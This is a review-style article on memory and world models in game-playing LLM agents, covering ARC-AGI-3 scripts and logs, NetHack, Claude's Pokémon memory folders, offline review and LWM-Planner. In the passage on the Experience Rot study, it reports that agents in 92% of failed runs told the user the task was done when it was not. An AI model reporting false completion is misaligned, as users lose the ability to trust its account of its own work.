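A complete record could not replace the simulator on its own, because it was little use to an agent that couldn't compute with it. When GPT-5.5 could only read its log, it scored 23.1%, no better than the 24.0% it scored with Python and no log. A complete history of queries was likewise not enough for the agents facing hidden automata.

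The agents often wrote simulators of the games. In m0r0, the agent wrote functions for how the blocks move, extended them as later levels added switches, and ran breadth-first search over the positions of both blocks, which found routes of more than 50 actions. In another game, Fable 5 wrote a script to test its model of the game against the log, and corrected a rule. Schema supplies this test as a tool, but Fable 5 wrote it without being asked. Strands Agents, a software kit whose developers built a harness on PRO-LONG's design, reached 99.95%. Its agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

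So PRO-LONG suggests that agents don't need to keep a written model, because they can write it again from the log. It doesn't show that they can work without writing one at all. Even the evidence that they don't need to keep one is limited, because emptying the workspace didn't remove everything the agent had written. Scripts from recent turns could still be in the context window, and the log preserved some of the agent's notes in its summaries of its plans.

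*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* compares four versions of Rodionov's agent. All four could use Python and a record of saved observations, but they differed in the world model they were required to maintain. The first needed only a prose description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator, the third was also regularly prompted to simplify it, and the fourth also had the checkers that replay the record. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how long the language model reasons.

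| Model and reasoning effort | Prose only | Plus simulator | Plus simplification | Plus replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

These scores are higher than those of Fox and colleagues partly because the agents could take up to 1,500 actions on each level. The simulator requirement lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with replay checks scored highest in all four, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as prose alone. It also came with ready-made templates, so the checks may not fully explain its higher scores. Each version played each game only once, so a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. A stronger model or more reasoning usually helped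 more than any change in the form of memory.

Prose seems to work even better with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and with only the prose requirement, completed all 183 public levels with 41% fewer actions than the human total. It scored 95.97%, compared with 98.77% with the replay checks, and used less than a third as many tokens as it did with them. The agent could still write throwaway scripts when needed.

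Maintaining a simulator takes effort that could go into playing, and it can keep an agent attached to a wrong idea. In one run with GPT-5.5, the version with replay checks scored 4.76% on a game where prose alone scored 90.56%, which Rodionov attributes to tunnel vision. In another run, the agent spent 1,008 actions on a first level that takes people 61. To address this, Rodionov added a prompt that, after repeated failures, sends the agent back to the record by asking what it may have overlooked and requiring a different plan.

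The record therefore seems more important to save than the simulator, at least when the agent is good at writing code. The agent can use the record to rebuild a lost simulator, but if it has only a mistaken simulator, it can't recover the observations needed to correct it. The replay checks fit this explanation, since they help by comparing the simulator with the record.

Saved rules matter more when an agent can't infer them from its log. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tests agents on workflows in which a tool call can have side effects that its response doesn't mention. In these tests, removing the store of verified hidden rules hurt results more than removing any other component, including the one that tracks the current state. Better log search can't recover side effects that were never logged, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 most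 consequences of an action appear on the next board, so an agent can work out the rule again.

### Newer systems and hidden games

By August 2026, several systems had near-perfect scores on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% with Claude Opus 5 in AVO, a harness it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. The model alone scored 30%. AVO's main agent has persistent memory and can write and run code, while a supervisor monitors it and steps in when it gets stuck. NVIDIA credits the system's design, but the gain combines the effects of memory, code and supervision, so the result doesn't show how much memory contributed. Memory and code tools don't guarantee a good score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an entry from May that gave both to OpenClaw, a general agent harness, scored 5.2% on the same games.

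Games that an agent's developers have never seen give better evidence. ARC Prize ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where each entry had to play such games without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Its agents test guesses about a game with short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context window fills up. Recording the rejected hypotheses should help prevent the wasted queries that Menaged and colleagues counted.

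The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, where "public" describes the ranking, not the 25 public games. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many choices, including compressing the model to fit the hardware and, in one submission, using weights trained by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games. The score shows that a system with this kind of memory can learn unfamiliar games, but it doesn't isolate what the files contributed.

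*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. The Duck, an earlier entry from the same team, had a very light harness that let the model write code and dropped the oldest messages when the context window filled. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt its results.

The newest frontier models can do well on hidden games without any files. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses on the semi-private set. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, called a provider adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its notes and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best adapter score, at a lower setting,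 was 99.9%. The December results that Faisal reports show the same gap in newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure |

Astra developed a compact notation for objects, controls and plans. One entry reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But the notes contained only what seemed important to the model when it wrote them. OpenAI had found a related problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game again every time from past moves and brief remarks. The harness also dropped old messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 boards. Keeping the reasoning, and condensing the history instead of dropping old messages, raised the score on the public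 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The agents in the automaton experiment also lost their reasoning between queries, so their results probably understate what those models could do.

A strong model can therefore keep a good enough world model in its context for games of this length, without searching a log or running code. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them simpler than most real work.

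### NetHack across several lives

Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a much longer game in which the player has to descend more than 50 levels of a dungeon and death is permanent. A winning run often takes tens of thousands of actions. Models learn many of NetHack's rules in training, so an agent's main problem is to keep track of one particular dungeon and learn from its deaths.

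The agent played five episodes in a row, and PRO-LONG kept the log from one to the next. The score is an estimate of the chance that a human player who had got that far would win. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five episodes scored 24.5% on average with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi K3, the scores were 11.3% and 5.1%. The best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the agent learns nothing, but that applies equally to the agents without a log. In the first episode, when there were no earlier episodes to search, the log made only a modest difference.

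Several runs with the log scored below 5% in their first one or two episodes and later reached 20% to 40%, while runs without it mostly kept scoring low. The best episode reached 40.8%. The highest score among the published single episodes was 20.6%, by GPT-6 Astra in a basic harness with no tools and only the last 16 observations.

However, all five episodes used the same random seed, so the agent returned to the same dungeon each time. The prompt even suggested using the log to track explored routes and stairs. Looking up where the stairs were is useful in that dungeon, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent also learned anything that would help in another one.

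## What agents keep when the rules change between levels

The NetHack agent returned to the same dungeon every time, so it could benefit just from knowing where the stairs were. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, each level keeps the controls of the one before but changes the layout, the objects and often the condition for winning. The agent isn't told what has changed.

What an agent learned on one level can therefore hurt it on the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleports the active character. The belief was wrong, but the level was easy enough to clear anyway. The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered.

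In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) traced the scripts and notes that agents wrote in seven runs to study what the agents carry from level to level. The agents used PRO-LONG's loop and its complete log. Each turn began without any memory of the previous conversation, so an agent kept only the log and what it had put in its files. When Fox and colleagues emptied their agent's workspace, by contrast, an old script could still survive in the context window.

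### What happens to old scripts

Wu and colleagues treat each level as a separate task and call the transition from one level to the next a boundary. An agent that finishes all 25 public games crosses 158 boundaries, and agents crossed 689 in total across the seven runs. The researchers used timestamps and level numbers to match 4,786 scripts to the levels on which the agents wrote them. They then checked whether any script written after the boundary imported or ran the old file (reuse by reference), contained one of its functions word for word (copying), or replaced it with a new version (rewriting). If they found none of these, they counted the old script as abandoned.

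The agents wrote 2,319 scripts on levels that they cleared before moving to another. They abandoned 1,726 of these scripts (74%) and rewrote 523. The other 70 were carried over only through references or copied functions. Of the 630 references between scripts, 597 linked scripts from the same level and 33 linked scripts from different levels.

For example, in the game sp80, the agent's simulator for level 5 starts by setting the board to 19 rows and 19 columns, and four other scripts from that level import it. Level 6 has a different board, so a script that imported the old simulator there would have the wrong board before it called any functions. Scripts like this were typical. Of the 273 scripts that other scripts referred to, 263 ran some code as soon as they were imported, and in 229 of them that code contained at least five fixed numbers.

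Copied functions crossed from one level to another more often than references did. Wu and colleagues found 562 cases where the same function body appeared in different scripts, and in 72 of them the scripts came from different levels. In one run of the game sk48, all 15 copied functions crossed levels, while all 19 references stayed within a level.

The 74% figure does not measure lost knowledge, because some scripts are needed only once, to locate the player or count the moves left. The count of copied functions also includes only those with identical text, so it would miss a rule that the agent retyped with a different variable name.

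### Rewriting a simulator for the next level

In the game su15, the agent's simulator for level 6 keeps five functions from its level 5 simulator unchanged and replaces four: those for the disc that the player moves, the pieces on the board, the units that chase the player, and the winning condition. The agent seems to have kept what holds throughout the game and replaced what held only on level 5. Wu and colleagues describe the five as the rules of the game and the four as the layout of level 5, but the winning condition is also a rule.

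In the run that includes su15, 230 of 734 scripts were new versions of earlier ones, and one script reached its twelfth version. The agent wrote each version as a new file instead of using its editing tool. When it rewrote a script after a level boundary, it kept fewer than half of the old functions on average.

An agent can also do this sorting when prompted. The simplification prompts in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* instruct it to separate level-specific data from common mechanics and to replace special cases with shared rules that take parameters. These prompts lowered the score only with the weakest combination of language model and reasoning effort, where repeated rewriting may have damaged a model of the game that was only partly right.

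### Seven runs that differ in too many ways

The seven runs range from almost perfect to very poor:

| Model and setup | Score | Levels cleared | Scripts written | Scripts abandoned at a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.82% | 116 | 898 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5, online mode | 98.33% | 181 | 675 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition mode | 96.87% | 179 | 680 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5, hints removed from the prompt | 99.95% | 183 | 734 | 74% |
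| Qwen3.8-27B, first prompt | 8.39% | 42 | 1,274 | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, second prompt | 6.78% | 36 | 477 | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, third prompt | 6.84% | 34 | 169 | 100% |

Strands Agents published the 99.95% run. Only the three Opus 5 runs reused any script across a boundary, by reference or by copying. Better memory habits may not explain their scores, and Wu and colleagues don't rank the runs or attribute any difference to a single cause. The runs differ in model, prompt, operating mode and the number of actions allowed per turn, and the Qwen agents also received a ready-made library for reading the log. No setup was run more than once, so there is no way to estimate how much is luck.

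The Qwen agents also had few chances to reuse anything, because they cleared fewer than two levels per game on average and reuse tends to start late. In the sk48 run, the first six levels had 13 scripts and one reference, while the last two had 31 scripts and 18 references. The 100% in the last row is based on only 17 scripts. A lack of chances is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.7, which cleared 116 levels and still reused nothing across them.

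### Notes that contradict themselves

Before these runs, Wu and colleagues had built an agent that kept its memory entirely as prose. It summarized its history and retrieved pieces of the summary into its prompt, and over 106 passes it compressed 2,416 entries into 106. It once guessed that a bar on the screen showed how many moves were left, and filed the guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS". From then on it treated the guess as fact, and nothing in the file distinguished the guess from a rule the agent had tested. If the agent had written the guess as a function that reduces the number of moves left after each move, it could have backtested it.

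Repeated summarizing can damage a model's memory even when the original lessons are correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model updated a text memory after each puzzle, and after ten rounds it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its memory from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, so the model starts using the lesson where it doesn't apply. Models that could choose between keeping raw examples and summarizing them mostly kept the examples, and were about twice as accurate as models that had to summarize.

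The later agents in the tracing study avoided this kind of loss because they added to their notes and never removed anything, but this left contradictory claims in the notes. In the game wa30, the agent in the 99.95% run first described the player as occupying two cells. In a later section, "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION", it called this wrong and gave a one-cell model. Eighty actions after that, under "MAJOR REVISION", it restored the two-cell model, which had been right all along. Both claims remain in the file, 65 lines apart, and neither is marked as withdrawn. An agent that always trusted the latest entry would have been wrong for those eighty actions.

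The agent could recover because its mistaken correction had changed only the notes. The log still contained every board, so a script could check how many cells change when the player moves. About 40% of the scripts in the seven runs open the log.

An agent still has to check what it remembers, however. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a saved item that the agent had followed. Some of the items were false, and others were true but didn't apply to the task. One rule contradicted the run from which the agent had derived it. The proposed remedy is to link each saved lesson to its source so that the agent can check the evidence before acting on it. The loop in the tracing study has neither these links nor an offline review, in which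 a model would reread and correct the notes between sessions.

### A control that reverses

An agent can use a log to catch a claim that was false when it wrote the claim down. The log helps less when a claim was true on the last level but is false on this one, because everything recorded so far is consistent with it. Wu and colleagues consider this the most damaging kind of error, and their clearest example is m0r0, the maze game with two blocks.

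The horizontal controls in m0r0 are mirrored, so one action can bring the blocks together or move them apart. The action that brings them together on level 4 has the opposite effect on level 5, and the direction reverses again on level 6. Call the level 4 direction +1 and the opposite direction −1. All three Opus 5 agents carried +1 into level 5 and failed at first. They then repaired their scripts in different ways:

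| Level | Correct direction | Agent that edited a constant | Agents that switched to a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | Uses +1, correct | Use +1, correct |
| 5 | −1 | Uses +1, wrong, then changes it to −1 | Use +1, wrong, then replace it with a parameter |
| 6 | +1 | Uses −1, wrong, then changes it back to +1 | Try both values and settle on +1 within a few actions |

In simplified form, the two repairs look like this:

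```python
# Edited constant
DIRECTION = -1                  # correct on level 5

def solve(board):
    return search(board, DIRECTION)

# Parameter
def solve(board, direction):
    return search(board, direction)
```

The edited constant always holds the direction that was right on the previous level, so it is wrong at the start of each new level in a game where the direction flips between levels. Correcting it helps only until the next level, because the code still treats the direction as fixed. The second version stores no direction. If the agent calls `solve(board)` without one, Python stops with an error, and the agent has to find the direction.

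Finding the direction can take just one action. Suppose the blocks are ten cells apart with no walls nearby, and each moves one cell per action. After one horizontal action they will be either eight or twelve cells apart, and the agent will know the direction for the rest of the level.

All three agents recorded the direction as a fact under each level's heading and the reversal on level 5 as a correction. None recorded the more useful observation that the direction has to be tested on every level. An agent could write this as "test the horizontal direction at the start of each level", so Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that only scripts can represent it. The advantage of code is that a function won't run without a value for the direction, whereas a model can overlook a sentence in a long file.

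Even code gives this protection only if the agent writes it correctly. In the maze game tu93, a Qwen agent wrote a level 2 simulator that took the step size as a parameter, with a default of 2. A call that omitted the step size would have used 2 without warning. On level 3, the agent rewrote the function as a table of fixed moves, so the step size became a constant again.

The evidence for using a parameter comes from three runs of one game, m0r0, and the scores don't show a benefit. The agent that kept editing its constant had the highest overall score, 99.95%. It lost about 1.25 points in total across 25 games, so it lost at most that much in m0r0. The two agents that used a parameter scored lower overall, but the reasons may be unrelated to m0r0.

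### Mistakes that leave no sign

Stale values did little harm in m0r0 because the next board showed the mistake. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on software that doesn't reveal such mistakes. An agent completed a task with a calendar, a to-do list or a mail client, and then did a similar one. In some runs, one detail of the software changed between the two tasks. For example, priority 1 changed from most urgent to least urgent. The software accepted the old value and returned the same confirmation as for a correct request.

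When the documentation gave a number's permitted range but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with experience of the current version always succeeded, but those with experience of the other version succeeded 23% of the time, so they would have done better with no memory. In 92% of the failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

These results complicate the lesson of m0r0, because the priority was already a parameter that the agents had to supply in every call, and they supplied it from memory. The two agents in m0r0 did better because they also tested the value. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that having the agent read back the stored result after each change worked, although it took more than twice as many model calls. Announcing that the software had been updated barely helped. The failure also appeared with every form of memory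 they tried, including conversation history, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills.

### Transfer to new levels and new tasks

The agents in the tracing study carried something useful into new levels. The five functions that survived in su15 still worked on a level the agent had never seen, but the level 5 simulator in sp80 would have failed as soon as another script imported it. Wu and colleagues never deleted an agent's files between levels to see how much worse it would do, so the study shows what the agents kept but not how much it helped them. Each game also had its own folder, so nothing could transfer from one game to another.

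Studies that measure the benefit on new tasks mostly favor text memories over code. *Metis* (2026) compares text and code memories from the same 90 tasks in a set of simulated apps, using GPT-4o, a fairly old model, as the agent. The agent solved 63.3% of the tasks without memory. With memories from all the tasks, including the one it was solving, it solved 78.9% using text and 75.6% using code, after the researchers had removed one broken tool by hand. With memories from only earlier tasks, it solved 73.3% using text and 53.3% using code, ten points below its score without memory.

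The agent could read a text memory and ignore advice that didn't fit. It saw only a short description of each code tool, so calling one meant running any mistakes in its code. It also tended to trust a tool's result, even when it was empty or wrong, without checking the apps. However, on tasks that the agent solved under all three conditions, code tools cut token use by 54%, compared with 38% for text memory.

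Parameters reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three benchmarks, with code skills that took task-specific values as parameters. Skills that agents derived from whole tasks lowered the average success rate, by 1.2 points for text skills and 4.1 for code skills. Skills derived from smaller subtasks raised it, by 1.9 points for text and 0.5 for code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model they tested, was an exception. With subtask skills, it did better with code than with text on two of the three benchmarks, so text's advantage may not last as models improve.

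This fits the tracing study better than it first appears. *Metis* classifies memory by how the agent uses it, so saved code counts as text memory if the agent reads it and as code memory if the agent calls it. By this definition, the agents in ARC-AGI-3 used their scripts as code within a level and mostly as text between levels, because they retyped or copied the parts they wanted and seldom called the old file.

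*Metis* proposes a system that deliberately makes a similar division. It saves new lessons as text and turns a plan into a tool only after the agent has selected that plan for several tasks. The model that writes the tool must turn anything that varies between tasks into a parameter. The system solved 66.7% of a separate set of tasks, compared with 62.3% with text alone, 60.2% with code alone and 56.1% without memory.

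## Playing long games from written notes

Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, tests an agent's notes over a much longer stretch than a level of ARC-AGI-3. The player walks from town to town, trains a team of creatures, and wins eight badges by beating gym leaders. An agent needs tens of thousands of actions to finish. The map and the rules never change, so a note about a cave can still be useful days later, but notes about the team, money, items and the player's position soon go out of date.

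In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 and started *Claude Plays Pokémon*, a livestream of the model playing the game. The harness gave the model screenshots, tools for pressing buttons, and a place to keep notes. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.7 had won three badges, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet, released a year earlier, never left the house where the game begins. On the stream, Sonnet 3.7 spent about three days in one cave, Mt. Moon. That May, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 was better at keeping memory files, citing a navigation guide the model had written while playing Pokémon.

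### Two memory folders

For Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), researchers gave several models a folder to read and write, and compared what they put in it. The fullest account of the results is 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), by a Chinese technology outlet also known as Machine Heart. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) adds the size of the folders. After about 10,000 steps, they looked like this:

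| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 2, plus the top level |
| Total text | about 978,000 characters | about 43,400 characters |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Some accounts give Fable 5 nine files because they leave out the one at the top level, `global.md`.

Sonnet 3.7 saved nearly everything, with a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. Most of this went out of date as the game moved on, and the model spent more and more time searching its files instead of playing. Around step 10,000, it began a fourth set of "main" memory folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and did not move in the game. At roughly four characters per token, its notes came to about 245,000 tokens, too many to fit in its 200,000-token context window at once.

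Fable 5's folder came to about 11,000 tokens. It saved only what the game doesn't show, such as plans for gym battles, which would exist nowhere else. The screen shows the player's money and position on every turn, so notes about them are redundant at best. Fable 5 used `global.md` for its current goals, its battle plans and its own rules for using the memory. One folder held directions for each route, and the other held strategies it had worked out.

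One of those strategies shows how weak the evidence behind a saved rule can be. After seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, Fable 5 added extra waits between its menu choices and caught it with the next ball. It then saved a rule to change rhythm after three failures in a row. An ordinary ball catches an undamaged Magikarp about one time in three, so seven misses in a row happen about 6% of the time, and the next ball would have had the same chance with the old rhythm. The rule is probably a superstition. It does little harm here, but nothing in the folder would have stopped a more harmful one.

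机器之心 also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game using a small set of notes on its current goal and next steps, which it revised as it played. The report gives no step count, so the run can't be compared with the other two at 10,000 steps.

### Better notes or a better player

The comparison can't show whether shorter notes helped Fable 5 win more badges, because the model changed along with the notes. Fable 5 came out 16 months after Sonnet 3.7. It is better at reading screenshots, navigating maps and planning battles, and would probably have won more badges even with an empty folder. It may also have retained more about Pokémon Red from its training. A model that has already learned which Pokémon are weak to water has less to write down, so the small folder could be a result of greater ability.

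Giving each model the other's folder would distinguish between these explanations. The notes would explain the difference in progress if Sonnet 3.7 got much further with Fable 5's ten files, but not if Fable 5 did just as well with Sonnet 3.7's 413. The removal test would be to run each model without a folder. Anthropic compared models with and without memory on a database task, and memory raised their scores. The accounts of the Pokémon experiment don't describe such a comparison or give the number of runs.

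The 17 wasted steps are more direct evidence because the files visibly took time away from the game, but they were only 17 of 10,000 steps.

### A building on the wrong side of the mountain

Anthropic also tested different notes in the same game situation, set at Mt. Moon, the cave that had held up Sonnet 3.7 on the livestream. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to enter the cave on the west side and leave on the east. A player who goes over a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the earlier road and can't climb back up.

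Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team, as a landmark. The Center is west of Mt. Moon, but Claude wrote in its notes that the Center was on the east side. When Claude next left the Center, it concluded that it had already passed Mt. Moon and marked the mountain as done. A few steps later it went over the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had been on the correct side and had walked too far west.

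The fall was evidence that the note was wrong, but Claude relied on the note to interpret the fall and settled on an explanation that didn't require changing it. It fell three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop instead of going around again, and the harness sent an automatic instruction to continue. Claude then retreated to Pewter City, the previous town, to heal and restock, and the run ended before it reached Cerulean.

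The Center had never been on the east side, so the memory was wrong from the start rather than out of date. By then it had led to a second false claim, "Mt. Moon is done." Claude could still have gone the wrong way if only the first claim had been corrected.

Anthropic then ran an offline review on the folder containing the mistake. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts of its earlier sessions, found the error and rewrote the notes. Starting from the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

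This is better evidence about notes than the badge counts, because it links one false sentence to one repeated failure. But there seems to have been only one run with each version, and Anthropic chose a folder it knew contained a mistake. The test shows that an offline review can repair a bad note. It doesn't measure how often a review finds an error nobody has pointed out, or adds a new one.

### Offline review

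Researchers at Letta and UC Berkeley earlier proposed a similar idea, "sleep-time compute", in which models use the idle time between interactions to reorganize the information they already have. Anthropic compares its own version, dreaming, to the way the brain replays recent experience during sleep. The practical reason for dreaming is that an agent in the middle of a task has to decide what to save before it knows what will matter, while a reviewer can look at the whole session afterward.

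The quality of a review depends on the record it is checked against. Zhang and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting a memory can make it worse, but in the Mt. Moon review Claude had the transcripts, so it could replace a wrong claim with an account of what had happened.

If the transcripts are there anyway, the agent could search them while it plays, as PRO-LONG's agents do. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the software company Hatchery, takes this view and states that dreaming adds no gain over logs on strong models. The claim is about memory benchmarks, where the agent usually has to answer a question about the past and so has a reason to search. At Mt. Moon, Claude had no reason to look up the Center because it thought it knew where the Center was. A scheduled review would happen even if the agent had no doubts, though a stronger model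 might begin to doubt its belief after the first fall.

Offline review can also move important notes to the top of the memory, where the harness loads them at the start of every session. This saves the agent a search, but any mistake in them also reaches every session, so the loaded part has to stay short. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which works as an index to the rest.

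Reviews sometimes organize material badly. 机器之心 describes two cases in which Claude built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from legal documents. In one, several agents wrote contract terms into the same table and overwrote each other's entries, and a brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts that the graders wanted. Coverage rose after Claude worked out better instructions, which assigned one agent and one page to each contract. In the other, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a longer wiki, with 68 pages and 203 kilobytes. More review did help on a much larger collection of company documents, where the score rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128.

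### LWM-Planner: facts that have to improve a prediction

Claude could save Fable 5's rule about Magikarp and the note about the Pokémon Center without testing either. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent, LWM-Planner, that tests facts before saving them. It keeps a list of short facts and adds a new one only if it helps the model predict what happened.

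In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode. An agent that can't see the holes might end its first episode by stepping down from row 2, column 0 to row 3, column 0. A language model then reads the whole episode and proposes new facts, such as `Hole@(3,0)`. To check this fact, the model goes through the episode again and predicts each next step with the fact in its prompt. At the last step, it predicts ordinary ice without the fact but correctly predicts the end of the episode with it. Because the fact reduces the prediction error, the agent keeps it. If a later episode contradicts a fact, the agent discards it.

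In the next episode, the agent is back at (2,0) and has to choose a move. The language model now does three jobs. It proposes actions, predicts the result of each, and estimates how good the resulting position is. The agent combines the answers into a score:

Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γ·V(o′)

Here r′ is the predicted reward for action a, λ is a small penalty for taking a step, V(o′) is the estimated value of the predicted next observation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With invented values of λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, and no reward until the goal, the decision could go like this:

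| Move | Score without the fact | Score with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Down to (3,0) | Predicts ice, value 0.6: −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.53 | Predicts a hole and the end of the episode, value 0: −0.01 |
| Right to (2,1) | Predicts ice, value 0.5: −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.44 | The same: 0.44 |

The fact makes the agent go right instead of walking into the same hole again. The real planner looks further ahead. If it looks three moves ahead with four candidate actions at each point, for example, one real move can take up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated moves, each predicted by the language model. Schema's search through a Python simulator takes far less computation per step, but someone has to write the simulator first, whereas LWM-Planner needs only the facts that the model was missing.

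Holt and colleagues tested the agent on versions of FrozenLake, on CrafterMini (a small text game) and on ALFWorld. It earned more reward over its episodes than agents that reasoned step by step, wrote criticisms of their own failures, or searched ahead without saved facts. Tests of the separate parts suggest that most of the gain came from the facts. Searching further ahead helps little if the model repeatedly predicts the wrong outcome, such as ice where there is a hole.

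However, the filter is weaker than a real test of prediction, because the model proposes a fact after seeing the whole episode and the agent then checks it on that same episode. `Hole@(3,0)` passes because it restates the event it has to predict, much as a table of recorded moves would pass a backtest. Holt and colleagues call the check a heuristic made in hindsight. The check might still have caught the mistake at Mt. Moon, since a model that placed the Center east of the mountain would not have predicted landing on the old road.

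They also give a bound on how much reward an agent of this general kind can lose:

loss ≲ 2ε/(1 − γ) + ε_plan + C·δ/(1 − γ)²

The first term comes from treating different situations as the same, which happens when the facts leave out something important. ε_plan is the planner's shortfall, δ is the error in predicting a single step, and C is a constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. If that number goes from 10 to 100, the weight on missing facts grows tenfold and the weight on prediction errors grows a hundredfold. This is a worst case, and Holt and colleagues use it only to motivate the design, without measuring any of the terms. But it gives a reason to care about small prediction errors in long tasks.

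### GLoW and the Jericho text games

A list of holes helps an agent avoid known dangers, but in a large text adventure the harder problem is often deciding where to look next when nothing the agent has tried earns points. Jericho is a collection of such games, including *Zork*. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) presents GLoW, an agent that keeps two kinds of knowledge about these games.

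The global part covers everything the agent has discovered so far and estimates which situations are worth returning to. The agent keeps a list of five promising ones. It picks one and makes three attempts from there, and the local part compares the attempts to identify which actions led to progress. Because the attempts share a starting point, it is easier to tell whether progress came from a good action or a good starting position than it would be in a single long playthrough.

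Using GPT-4.1-mini and 1,000 game steps, GLoW did better on Jericho than earlier language-model agents, averaged over three random seeds. It also matched reinforcement-learning systems that needed 800 times as many interactions, or about 800,000 steps. The small model makes this more impressive, but any language model may have been trained on walkthroughs of famous text adventures, unlike a reinforcement learner starting from scratch.

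GLoW uses "world model" loosely. Its knowledge is mainly about which situations are valuable and which actions have helped, not what state each action leads to. That is useful for exploration, but it depends on being able to return to the same situation for another attempt, as a game allows. An agent that has sent an email usually can't try other versions from the same starting point.

### Slay the Spire 2

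*Slay the Spire 2* is a card game in which the player builds a deck while going through a series of fights. Cards, rewards and routes vary between games, so remembering a path doesn't help. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the game in *AgenticSTS* to test which parts of a memory help. In a typical game, which takes 80 minutes, the language model makes 67 important decisions. Simple code or a cheaper model can handle the roughly 500 smaller ones. People win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty, according to the developer.

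The harness builds a new prompt for each decision and never includes the transcript of earlier decisions. The prompt has five parts: fixed instructions, the legal actions for this kind of decision, relevant game rules from a database, summaries of earlier games, and "skills", which are short pieces of strategic advice that the harness adds in particular situations. Because the parts are separate, the researchers can remove one without changing the others.

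They played ten games with each of five versions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro at the lowest difficulty:

| Version | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no memory | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no memory | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt, skills from filled-in templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Skills written by people, plus summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

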